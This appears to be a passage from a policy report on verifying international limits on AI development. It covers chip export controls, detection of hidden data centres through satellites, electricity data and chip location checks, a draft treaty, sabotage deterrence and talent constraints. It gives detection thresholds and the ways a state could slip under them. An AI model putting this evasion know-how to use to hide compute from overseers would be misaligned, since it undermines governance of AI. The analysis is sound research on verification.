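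Matching the frontier would be harder. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be almost 50 times larger than Grok 4's by the end of 2027. All 800,000 chips, running for nine months, would provide about a third of the compute for one such run. China could add smuggled chips and older stock, but it would then have few chips left for experiments or serving users.

A cap on a rival's chips can help governments limit how many AI systems the rival can run. It is less useful for stopping the rival from training any model above a fixed level of danger, since one concentrated project might reach that level with a small share of those chips.

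### How the limits wear out

A hardware shortage gives companies a reason to develop substitutes. CXMT began producing a new generation of ordinary memory in September 2026, using four DUV passes for patterns that its foreign rivals print with EUV. 虎嗅网's *长鑫存储宣布第五代DRAM技术平台G5量产，工艺达1c节点级别* (2026) puts this memory in roughly the same class as the leading companies' newest, though each bit costs more to make. For this product, lacking EUV now mostly raises the cost of production.

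Substitutes also improve once they have customers. Chinese chipmakers used to avoid domestic lithography machines because ASML's were more productive. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has required them to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Domestic machines made up 35 percent of their equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. The domestic share in lithography was only 18 percent, mostly in older and less demanding equipment.

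Limits on chip production also matter less as chips accumulate. AI chips usually work for several years, so the number in use grows even if a factory's output stays constant. If a country makes the same number of chips every year and none fail, it will have three times as many after three years as after one.

Better algorithms also get more from each chip. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, algorithms become nine times as efficient over the same two years. Together with the tripled chip stock, this gives the country 27 times as much effective compute, even though its factories have not grown.

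The same country still falls behind in a race. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the frontier gains 225-fold in effective compute over those two years, so the country's gap to it grows about eightfold. A hardware limit can therefore stop keeping a country from a fixed level of capability even as the country falls further behind the frontier.

When a limit weakens, governments can restrict more inputs, such as spare parts, servicing or components for domestic machines, but every country that supplies them must cooperate. The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to about 20 percent in 2026, which may make the Dutch government more willing to agree.

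## Can inspection and monitoring stop a state that will pay to hide a project?

Verification gives other governments information about a project, whereas a tax or an export charge changes its cost. If inspectors find a secret data centre, rivals can cut off its owner's chip supply, impose sanctions or restart their own projects. Spending more therefore helps a violator only if it keeps the project secret.

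A project gets harder to hide as it grows, because every extra building needs power and every extra employee might talk. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it that year is 61 percent if 500 people know and 14 percent if 2,000 know.

A repressive state can hide a project much better than this simple model suggests. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built up a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees. Western governments suspected this but had little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The convention provided for no inspections, so the case is mostly evidence about treaties that rely on trust.

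### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the verification of an AI agreement into three tasks:

- preventing the misuse of declared chips
- tracking new chips
- finding undeclared capacity, meaning chips or data centres that a state has not reported

They consider only what is technically possible, and leave out legal and commercial obstacles.

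Inspectors would have permanent access to data centres that house declared chips. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the work that operators say they did. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they could have the power cut off and check that it stayed off. This would be crude and expensive, but it would stop the data centre from training anything.

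New chips are also fairly easy to track, because few companies make the essential parts. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and follow them to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. A full count would still require China to let foreign inspectors into its chip factories, which it has never done.

If inspectors can track every new chip, they only have to search for chips that existed before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail first. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that these paid more attention to declared chips than to undeclared ones.

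Nuclear inspectors made a similar mistake in Iraq. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, while Iraq secretly worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors discovered the full programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency later obtained wider rights to look for undeclared activity in countries that accept them.

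### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then have roughly a million chips at most, and only if one owner held all the missing ones. This limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about ten days.

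Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites and used only public sources. Governments could learn much more from customs records, building permits and informants.

Barnett points out that smuggled chips are harder to count because their final owners often leave no formal records. If Nanos and colleagues' estimate is right, at least a million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. Barnett also warns that a government expecting an agreement might stockpile chips before it takes effect. It would therefore help to start tracking chips years before anyone signs a treaty.

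### How small a site can outsiders find?

Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of around 2,000 square metres but draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Removing that heat requires cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

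The table gives the size of different sites and how long each would take to repeat the Grok 4 run.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to repeat the Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Just over 100 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 2.8 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | 28 years |
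| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 280 years |

The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program in 2025 that looks for data centres in satellite images. In tests it found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, largely from this evidence, that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them.

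If a state does try to hide a project, they conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Both findings are tentative. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. There is even less research on deliberate concealment.

A hidden site of 100,000 chips could repeat the Grok 4 run soon enough to be useful, but it could not keep up in an open race. If frontier runs are almost 50 times larger by the end of 2027, this site would need about 14 years to complete one. Hidden capacity is therefore most dangerous when an agreement is holding everyone else back.

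### What can electricity data reveal?

A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites that exchange updates over the internet. Parshall studied whether electricity data could reveal such sites in the United States. The smallest sites in the study have 16 H100s and draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households.

Inspectors can use electricity meters to distinguish AI training from most other activity because training runs day and night. Its load factor, which is average power use divided by peak power use, is therefore close to 1. A shop that averages 50 kilowatts and peaks at 100 has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical for a business. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical load factor above 0.9, so inspectors could visit all such buildings.

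Grid operators can also compare the power entering a local line with the total metered on that line. If the gap is larger than normal losses, somebody is using unmetered power. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that each grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts, roughly as much as a 16-chip site. The utility eventually reduced the theft by more than 80 percent.

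Chips that share a meter with a much larger user, such as a factory, are harder to find. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide 16 chips in this way, and proposes inspecting them at random. The chance of finding at least one hidden site is roughly:

chance = 1 − (1 − hidden sites ÷ possible sites)^inspections

A training run of 10^26 FLOP within two years would need about 131 hidden sites. If inspectors visit 5,300 of the 235,000 possible sites over those two years, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Bigger runs need more sites, which makes them easier to catch:

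| Size of training run | Hidden 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance | Inspections a year in the inspectors' worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The figures depend on inspectors always recognising hidden chips when they visit. If they recognised them only half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

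Parshall also considers how likely detection has to be to deter a violator. A rational violator goes ahead if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from a secret project equals the penalty for being caught, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. A state that values the project nine times as much as it fears the penalty will go ahead unless the chance exceeds 90 percent. Deterring a cost-insensitive state therefore requires better detection, but this need not be much more expensive. Raising the chance from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections. A larger problem is that if a state barely fears the penalty, even near-certain detection won't deter it.

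Parshall's numbers apply to private violators inside the United States, where the government can trust its own meters and send its own inspectors. A state that hides its own project controls the grid data and can withhold or falsify it. The method would then work only if foreign governments could install their own meters or visit sites. They can use satellites without the state's permission, but satellites are much less sensitive to small sites.

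### Which tools exist now?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, meaning the use of thousands of chips for several months. Three rely on people and need little new technology: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

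Each of the six methods could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat them all. But Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Nobody knows how well the other three would work, because that depends on how loyal the staff are and how well they lie.

Ansari rated 20 hardware-based tools by how close they are to use. The table combines some of these ratings with Baker and colleagues' findings.

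| Tool | What it does | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Confirms which chips a site has | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Show who used how many chips | Usable now, if the companies cooperate |
| Power monitoring | Detects large computing sites | Usable now, but can't identify AI by itself |
| Chip registry | Follows each chip from factory to destruction | Needs some engineering |
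| Location checks | Confirm roughly where a chip is | Needs some engineering; versions that resist tampering need research |
| Recorders between chips | Compare data traffic with declared work | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
| Operation counters on chips | Measure how much training a chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
| Remote off-switches | Disable chips without a valid licence | Needs research |
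| Joint approval codes | Let a training run start only if several governments agree | Speculative |

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded question and times the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is no more than 600 kilometres away. The owner can't make a distant chip beat this limit by spending more. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

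In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The software could help companies prove that they follow the rules, but a state with a secret project would not install it. Barnett therefore suggests that governments require location checks on new chips, and that the chips work only while the check is running. Such a rule would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

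Operation counters could show whether a declared data centre was doing forbidden training, but they would not be widespread until 2032 to 2034, even if chip designers started immediately. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the sites.

Software can also look for patterns in power use and network traffic that are typical of AI training. In one test it recognised training with 95 percent accuracy, according to Ansari, but the users were not trying to fool it. No study has systematically measured how well it works against deliberate deception, which is what matters for a hostile state.

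Ansari argues that governments shouldn't wait for tamper-proof equipment, because it may be enough for inspectors to be able to detect tampering. The IAEA relies on this principle when it seals nuclear equipment. Inspectors who find a broken seal know where to look, even though it doesn't prove that the state is building a bomb.

### What would a full agreement look like?

The most detailed draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint council, which could later admit other countries.

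| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for some safe uses |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in declared facilities within 120 days |
| Chip register | Gives locations, types and quantities, with updates at least every 90 days |
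| Moving chips | Needs 14 days' notice and approval |
| New chips | Inspectors track them from the factory, and unmonitored factories stop production |
| Suspicious sites | Up to 20 challenge inspections per country a year, with access within 24 hours |

The Grok 4 training run used several hundred times as much computing power as the draft agreement allows. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the limit, which is why the draft lets people own that many without declaring them. But 10,000 H100s would reach it in little more than a day, so the hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out could easily violate the agreement.

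Inspectors' work would also get harder every year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, which weakens any limit on compute. Within about two years, the site a violator needs could shrink from one with 10,000 chips, which satellites can usually find, to one with 1,000, which could pass for a hotel. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, which requires some monitoring of researchers.

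Challenge inspections let one country demand a visit to a particular site in another. The draft allows only 20 a year, compared with the thousands of random visits in Parshall's study. Forty random visits over two years would have only a 2 percent chance of finding at least one of 131 hidden sites among 235,000 possible ones. Challenge inspections would be much more useful for checking sites that satellites or informants had already identified.

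The council must also approve each challenge inspection by consensus. As long as the United States and China are its only members, each could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote against it, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. If one side blocked an inspection, the other could still treat the refusal as a sign of guilt.

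Military sites are an especially difficult case, and a state project would probably be located at one. The draft allows less physical access to sensitive facilities and more automated monitoring, but the monitoring technology isn't ready. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Those inspectors could count missiles without learning how to copy them, but inspectors at an AI project might see code and data that their own country could use.

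Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign their agreement, but argue that leaders would become willing if they believed superintelligence might cause human extinction. This belief would also help verification, because a state that shared it would have less reason to cheat and more of its employees might report a secret project.

### What if a state refuses or gets caught?

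Under the draft, countries that stay outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. This would seriously hurt a country that imports all its chips. It would hurt China less, because China makes some of its own, so an agreement without China would resemble today's export controls.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. A determined state might instead expel the inspectors and keep the chips. With 100,000 H100s, it could exceed the draft's training limit in three hours and repeat the Grok 4 training run in just over 100 days. Verification would alert other governments, but they would have only weeks or months to act.

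A longer warning would require fewer chips or less national control over them. Scher and colleagues mention putting important data centres in third countries, or giving the United States and China the power to switch off each other's chips. They left both ideas out of the draft. They also decided against destroying existing chips, because people could still use them safely.

North Korea's nuclear program is a discouraging precedent for stopping a project after it is detected. In 1992 inspectors found that the country had misreported its plutonium. A deal with the United States froze its reactor from 1994 to 2002, then collapsed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations imposed sanctions, but the country kept its weapons. Detection and diplomacy delayed the program, but the penalties were too weak to stop a government willing to let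 its people bear them.

If sanctions fail, the draft allows "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The attacking state would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such threats could deter states even without a treaty. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back because it expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain dominance through AI before it succeeds. Rivals might begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres.

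Large data centres are vulnerable because they are hard to hide and depend on power lines and cooling equipment that an attacker could damage. Covert sabotage would also be less likely to start a war than an air strike. A cost-insensitive state could afford repairs, but it couldn't recover the lost time by spending more.

The threat of attack works only if rivals can tell when a project is becoming dangerous. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a training run that is about to produce a breakthrough looks much like any other from outside. A rival might act too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Rivals therefore need much of the same information that a treaty would require, but they have no inspectors to collect it.

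Leaders might also be unwilling to carry out the threat. Barnett recognises this problem but expects that leaders who feared AI enough to restrain their own projects would also be ready to enforce the rules on others. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China has hundreds. Beijing knows that an American president would have to be very sure of the danger before bombing a Chinese data centre.

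Even a successful attack may only delay a project or drive it into secrecy. The Stuxnet computer virus destroyed around 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in about 2010, but Iran replaced them. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 pushed Iraq into a secret and more determined weapons programme. Inspectors failed to find that programme in the 1980s. An AI project may be even harder to set back, because a state can keep copies of a partly trained model in several places and resume training on other chips.

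Threats of sabotage can also undermine verification. A complete register of data centres helps inspectors, but an attacker could also use it as a list of targets, so a state that expects an attack has a good reason to leave some sites out. If an agreement combines a register with the right to attack, as Scher and colleagues' draft does, its members need to believe that honest reporting will keep them safe.

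### Have the United States and China agreed to any checks?

Recent talks between the United States and China have produced no public limits that inspectors could check. In September 2026, Axios reported that Washington had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

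US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that this promise appeared in no written statement. Even a written promise would be very hard to verify, because satellite images can't show whether an officer or a computer made a decision.

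These steps resemble the first two of the six stages that Scher and colleagues imagine leading to a full agreement. In those two stages, the two governments would make joint declarations, open secure channels and exchange some information about data centres. They would not test ways to check how chips are used until the third stage.

Governments can do some of the preparation without a treaty. They can already trace chips within their own borders, pay for research on monitoring devices and test them in their own data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research, including some for finding covert projects. If the two governments later decide they want limits, the time needed to develop these tools could determine how soon an agreement starts.

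## Is expert labour a limit that money cannot lift?

Training a frontier model requires researchers and engineers with experience that few people have. A state project can outbid companies for them, but higher pay can't quickly increase the number of people with that experience. Inspectors who can't find a hidden data centre might also still notice the people who work there.

### How many people can train a frontier model?

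Scher and colleagues made the most detailed public estimates. They added up the contributors that developers had named for six models and got 2,708 people: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and a combined 544 for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. They then raised the total to about 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic and xAI had not published enough detail to be counted.

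| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People one laboratory head would trust with a very expensive training run | Under 150 | A 2025 interview with David Luan, then at Amazon |
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists, rounded up |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
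| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |

These numbers are rough. Google's list is almost seven times as long as Kimi K2's, partly because companies differ in whom they credit. Luan's figure is one manager's opinion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI.

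The three Chinese models each had between 168 and 199 named contributors. A state project of similar size, with 200 people, would need only 4 percent of the 5,000 technical staff. It would have more trouble finding leaders, since 20 leaders would be at least 13 percent of Luan's group.

Large states could afford these people. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At that price, all 150 people in Luan's group would cost $15 billion. That is about an eighth of what the United States would spend in a year on an AI project that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project. A smaller country with a yearly budget of $12 billion could not pay that much even if it bought no chips.

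Experienced people can also build a new laboratory fairly quickly. Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with about a dozen researchers, many of them from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the company released Grok 4 two years later. Other staff can learn from experienced colleagues on the job.

Barnett argues that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing, because the group is so small. Colleagues would see them leave, and other researchers would notice that they had stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A state that takes over an existing AI company avoids most of this problem, because the staff already work together.

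### Knowledge that nobody has written down

New staff can't learn tacit knowledge from documents, because it is skill that people have not put into words, and perhaps can't, such as how to ride a bicycle. In AI, it probably includes judging which ideas will work in a large training run, since many that work in small experiments fail at that scale.

The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, summarise their 1995 study of such knowledge in nuclear weapons design. They interviewed designers at the two main American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and compared the histories of several countries' programmes. The designers insisted that even their best computer simulations did not replace human judgement. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

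The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Its scientists tried to copy the bomb but still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. They took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it took five years and produced a different design.

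The British also underestimated how many people they would need. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a 1944 plan for a nuclear research establishment allowed for fewer than 400 staff to work on both reactors and weapons. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, excluding industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. Staff had to work out how to make crucibles that molten plutonium would not corrode. They never found a way to stop the explosive charges from shrinking unevenly during casting, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

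But these delays had other causes too. Both countries had to build an industry to produce plutonium, so we cannot tell from their timelines how long the design work alone would have taken. Of the four countries that moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs after the United States, three did so faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie also notes that later programmes could buy computers and machines to do work that people once had to do by hand.

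Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will slow it, raise its cost and make early failures more likely. Dennis reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. If AI were similar, a shortage of experts would be a binding limit in a race that ends within a few years, but not over several decades.

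AI skills probably take less time to learn than weapons design. A weapons designer could see only a few full tests a year, while an AI researcher can run many small experiments in a week. Chinese developers publish detailed papers, and an engineer can copy software exactly, but not a metal casting. The largest training runs are an exception, since each costs hundreds of millions of dollars and few people get to practise on them.

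### Why did well-funded nuclear programmes stall?

A state can also hire good people and waste their time. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, compared 17 nuclear weapons programmes:

| Programme began | Programmes | Built a bomb | Average time for those that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Six of the later programmes failed, and Iran's was still undecided. These programmes should have been faster than earlier ones, because nuclear technology had become more widely available. Hymans attributes the slowdown mainly to leaders who tried to motivate scientists with threats and rewards instead of respecting their professional judgement. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, a later article, adds that the pattern remains if researchers classify the programmes differently.

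Iraq is Hymans's main example. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, ran the programme in the late 1980s and made scientists compete by repeating one another's work. In 1987 Kamel asked the engineer Mahdi Obeidi how long a working centrifuge would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave the team 45 days, and in the rush an expensive rotor cracked on its first test. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had made no weapons-grade uranium.

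MacKenzie gives a somewhat different explanation, that Iraq lacked skilled staff and had to take the harder route of enriching uranium after Israel bombed its reactor. The two accounts are compatible, because frightened scientists learn and cooperate badly. Both suggest that Iraq's money and imported equipment were not enough.

Hymans's counterexample is China, which was much poorer but succeeded. Nie Rongzhen, whom a Carnegie Endowment review (2013) describes as an organisational genius, protected its scientists. Hymans argues that the programme did well while the Communist Party kept Mao from interfering. Stalin's physicists also kept much of their professional independence, even though the secret police ran the project. Authoritarian rule therefore does not guarantee failure.

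Hymans's sample of seventeen programmes is small, and knowing that a programme failed can make it look badly managed. Export controls and inspections also became stricter over time, which could partly explain the slowdown, although Hymans points out that it began at least 20 years before they became a serious obstacle.

A state that lacks experts may also be unable to identify them. After the Second World War, Argentina's president, Juan Perón, recruited scientists from Nazi Germany and put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of nuclear research. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, which was false. A rich government with no AI industry of its own could make a similar mistake. Officials in China or the United States could choose people with a record of successful training runs.

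### Does China depend on researchers who trained abroad?

The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of the 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could find, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Ten of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers had done the same. About 70 percent of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China.

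Eighty of the researchers had worked or studied at an American institution. They were the most cited group, so foreign training may matter more for leaders than for the team as a whole. Johnston and Zegart's earlier version of the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63 percent of those with American ties had spent only one year in the United States. The data come from one company's publications and do not show who did the most important work, but they are good evidence that China can staff a frontier project largely with people it trained itself.

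Beijing is trying to keep these experts. In early 2026, DeepSeek's researchers were the first to face pressure to hand in their passports, and The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that the curbs then spread to other companies. By May, leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

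Since 15 September, China has also been able to bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger its "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Later that month, 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need permission to leave. The requirement is not a general ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers.

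China restricted specialists' travel abroad partly because of Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus, which Beijing ordered Meta to undo. The limits could backfire, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), because ambitious researchers may decide to leave early in their careers, before they become important enough for the state to stop them.

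In the short run, the limits probably help a Chinese state project because they make it harder for foreign companies to hire its staff and for the staff to pass information abroad. But they also prevent some researchers from learning from foreign colleagues, and Hymans's work suggests that people who feel trapped may work less well. To attract foreigners, China introduced a visa in October 2025 for young science and technology graduates that does not require a job offer.

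### What have American visa rules done?

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers, if the worker was outside the country. The order initially ran for one year. For a university hiring a young researcher at $70,000, the upfront payment would have exceeded a year's salary, but for an AI company paying $1 million it would have been only a tenth. The government could also waive the payment for hires in the national interest, which would presumably include staff for a state project.

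A rule that took effect in February 2026 gives better-paid applicants a higher chance in the H-1B lottery. That should help AI companies hire senior researchers but makes it harder for recent graduates to stay.

American policy on Chinese students has been inconsistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" their visas, especially those of students in critical fields. In August Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 of them. Turning students away would deprive American laboratories of the graduates who would have stayed, and would probably do little to slow a Chinese state project, because many of DeepSeek's researchers trained entirely in China.

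Secrecy could restrict an American state project more than visa rules do. A full security clearance normally requires citizenship, and many of America's AI researchers are foreign. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. Some of those educated in China had since become American citizens, but a classified project would still have to exclude many of the best candidates or make exceptions for them.

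### Could governments limit the research itself?

An agreement that limits only chips would weaken as algorithms improve, so some proposals would also restrict AI research. Inspectors can't rely on finding the chips that researchers use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis that found researchers developed about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster that small, but confirming that a method works at full scale takes far more chips and is therefore easier to detect.

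The catalogue lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance or preventing violations:

| Target | Number | Examples | What people would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations | Privacy at home and in communications |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI that checks code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, review before publication | Privacy at work and freedom to publish |
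| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, checks on what users ask AI models to do | Users' privacy |
| Spread of know-how and models | 3 | Secrecy about algorithms, limits on models that can do AI research | Open science and access to models |

Some of these measures are cheap and fairly harmless. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could offer similar rewards to people who report secret AI projects, along with asylum for them and their families. China's travel limits would make asylum harder to reach, especially now that they cover some relatives.

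Other mechanisms might require high-risk researchers to register their plans in advance, work in secure rooms without their own phones and let inspectors oversee software that records what they do. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would also forbid people to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Such a ban could violate the constitutional right to free speech in the United States. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could settle the question.

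According to the catalogue, governments could use these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. For example, a government could label a critic's work as prohibited AI research and search the critic's computer. Automated checks that alert a human only to likely violations would reduce the intrusion, but inspectors would need to trust the AI that does the checking.

The catalogue's informal guess is that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. This depends on researchers fearing punishment, and those in a state project have little reason to, because their own government would be protecting them. That government might even sit in on their interviews with foreign inspectors, since the catalogue suggests that a researcher's home country could oversee such interviews to prevent misconduct.

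Paying researchers to do something else would be less intrusive. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up the International Science and Technology Center, which funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists to keep them from selling their skills. A similar programme could employ AI researchers whose work became illegal. It would help more with researchers who had lost their jobs than with those a state still wanted to employ.

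### What happens when AI does the research?

Limits on expert labour matter less if AI can do the work. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, with humans supervising, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each task Claude had led.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI assistance with research probably caused most of this acceleration.

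If models lead 26 percent of the work and supervision takes no time, the same staff can do 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74). At 90 percent, they could do ten times as much. The real gains would be smaller, because supervision takes time and experiments still have to wait for chips. Even so, a state project that could hire only 50 good researchers might eventually do work that once took several hundred.

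A smaller team is also easier to hide. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance per year of reporting the project, a team of 50 has a 95 percent chance of staying secret for a year, compared with 61 percent for a team of 500. Interviews and whistleblower rewards would become less useful. Inspectors would also have to find even small groups of chips, because a trained model can run on few of them. The catalogue therefore suggests preventing the development of models that can automate AI research. For instance, governments could limit code to 5 percent of a model's training data, although this would also make the model worse at ordinary programming.

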